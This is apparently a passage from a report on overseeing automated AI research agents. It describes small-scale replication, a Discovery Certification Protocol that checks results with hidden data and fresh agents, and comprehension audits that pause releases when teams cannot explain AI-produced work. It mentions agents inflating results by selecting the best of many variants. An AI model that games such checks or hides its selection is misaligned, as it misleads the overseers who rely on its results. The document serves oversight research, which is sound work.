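Testing a method doesn't always require the full experiment. Salunkhe and colleagues chose the configuration in each paper that needed the least compute while still supporting the main claim, and limited the benchmark to results they estimated would take at most 96 hours on an H100 GPU. Faraday had one hour and a seventh of a GPU, so it often had to design a smaller version of the experiment. A small version can fail because the effect appears only at a larger scale. Before the larger run, the overseer should therefore ask the agent to predict what a small version will show.

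With a limited budget, the overseer must also choose between writing new implementations and running more seeds. In *The Implementation Lottery*, most programs had the same accuracy with all three seeds, so a new implementation was usually more informative than another seed. A second seed per program was worthwhile only if writing a program cost at least 10 to 13 times as much as training it once. The models were small and trained on tables of data. Where results vary more between seeds, as they often do for neural networks, extra seeds are worthwhile at a lower ratio of writing cost to training cost.

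If even a small version is impossible, a full log and a selection rule registered in advance are the best remaining protection.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol and comprehension audits

The Discovery Certification Protocol has three tests. The first uses hidden data to check that the result is a useful improvement. In the second, fresh agents try to match the result using the same starting information, but without the original agent's measurements. The third compares agents that receive truthful feedback with agents that receive uninformative messages.

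In two examples with real data, none of 96 fresh agents matched the result, which puts another such agent's chance of success below 4.7% with 99% confidence. The test was fairly easy to pass because the original agent's measurements went straight into the scored table. Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates. Two other complete audits cost $54 and $61 in model use, so the protocol could be affordable for the 40 costly decisions.

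The examples also show why an overseer shouldn't treat every failed repetition as a contradiction. When agents started again with truthful feedback, only 9 of 30 reached the original score in one example and 16 of 30 in the other. Both original results were valid, so penalising the failures would have meant false alarm probabilities of 70% and 47%.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits in which independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and ask the team responsible to explain it without AI help. If the team fails, any release that depends on the work stops until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything. The penalties apply to the organisation, not to individuals.

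Auditors would choose some work at random and some because of warning signs. If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 random audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance would take 90.

Comprehension audits don't repeat any experiments. A team may fully understand how it picked the best of 20 variants, so a pass is evidence against selection only if the auditors ask about the other 19. The protocol addresses selection more directly because it registers the selection rule and records every run. But the audits also cover work that can't be repeated, and they put pressure on people, who are more clearly able to respond to it than an AI system is. Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people who feel accountable for a decision check automated advice more carefully.

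No laboratory has yet tried comprehension audits. The proposed pilot would have no power to stop a release, so it could show whether the audits find gaps in understanding but not whether the threat of a pause changes behaviour.
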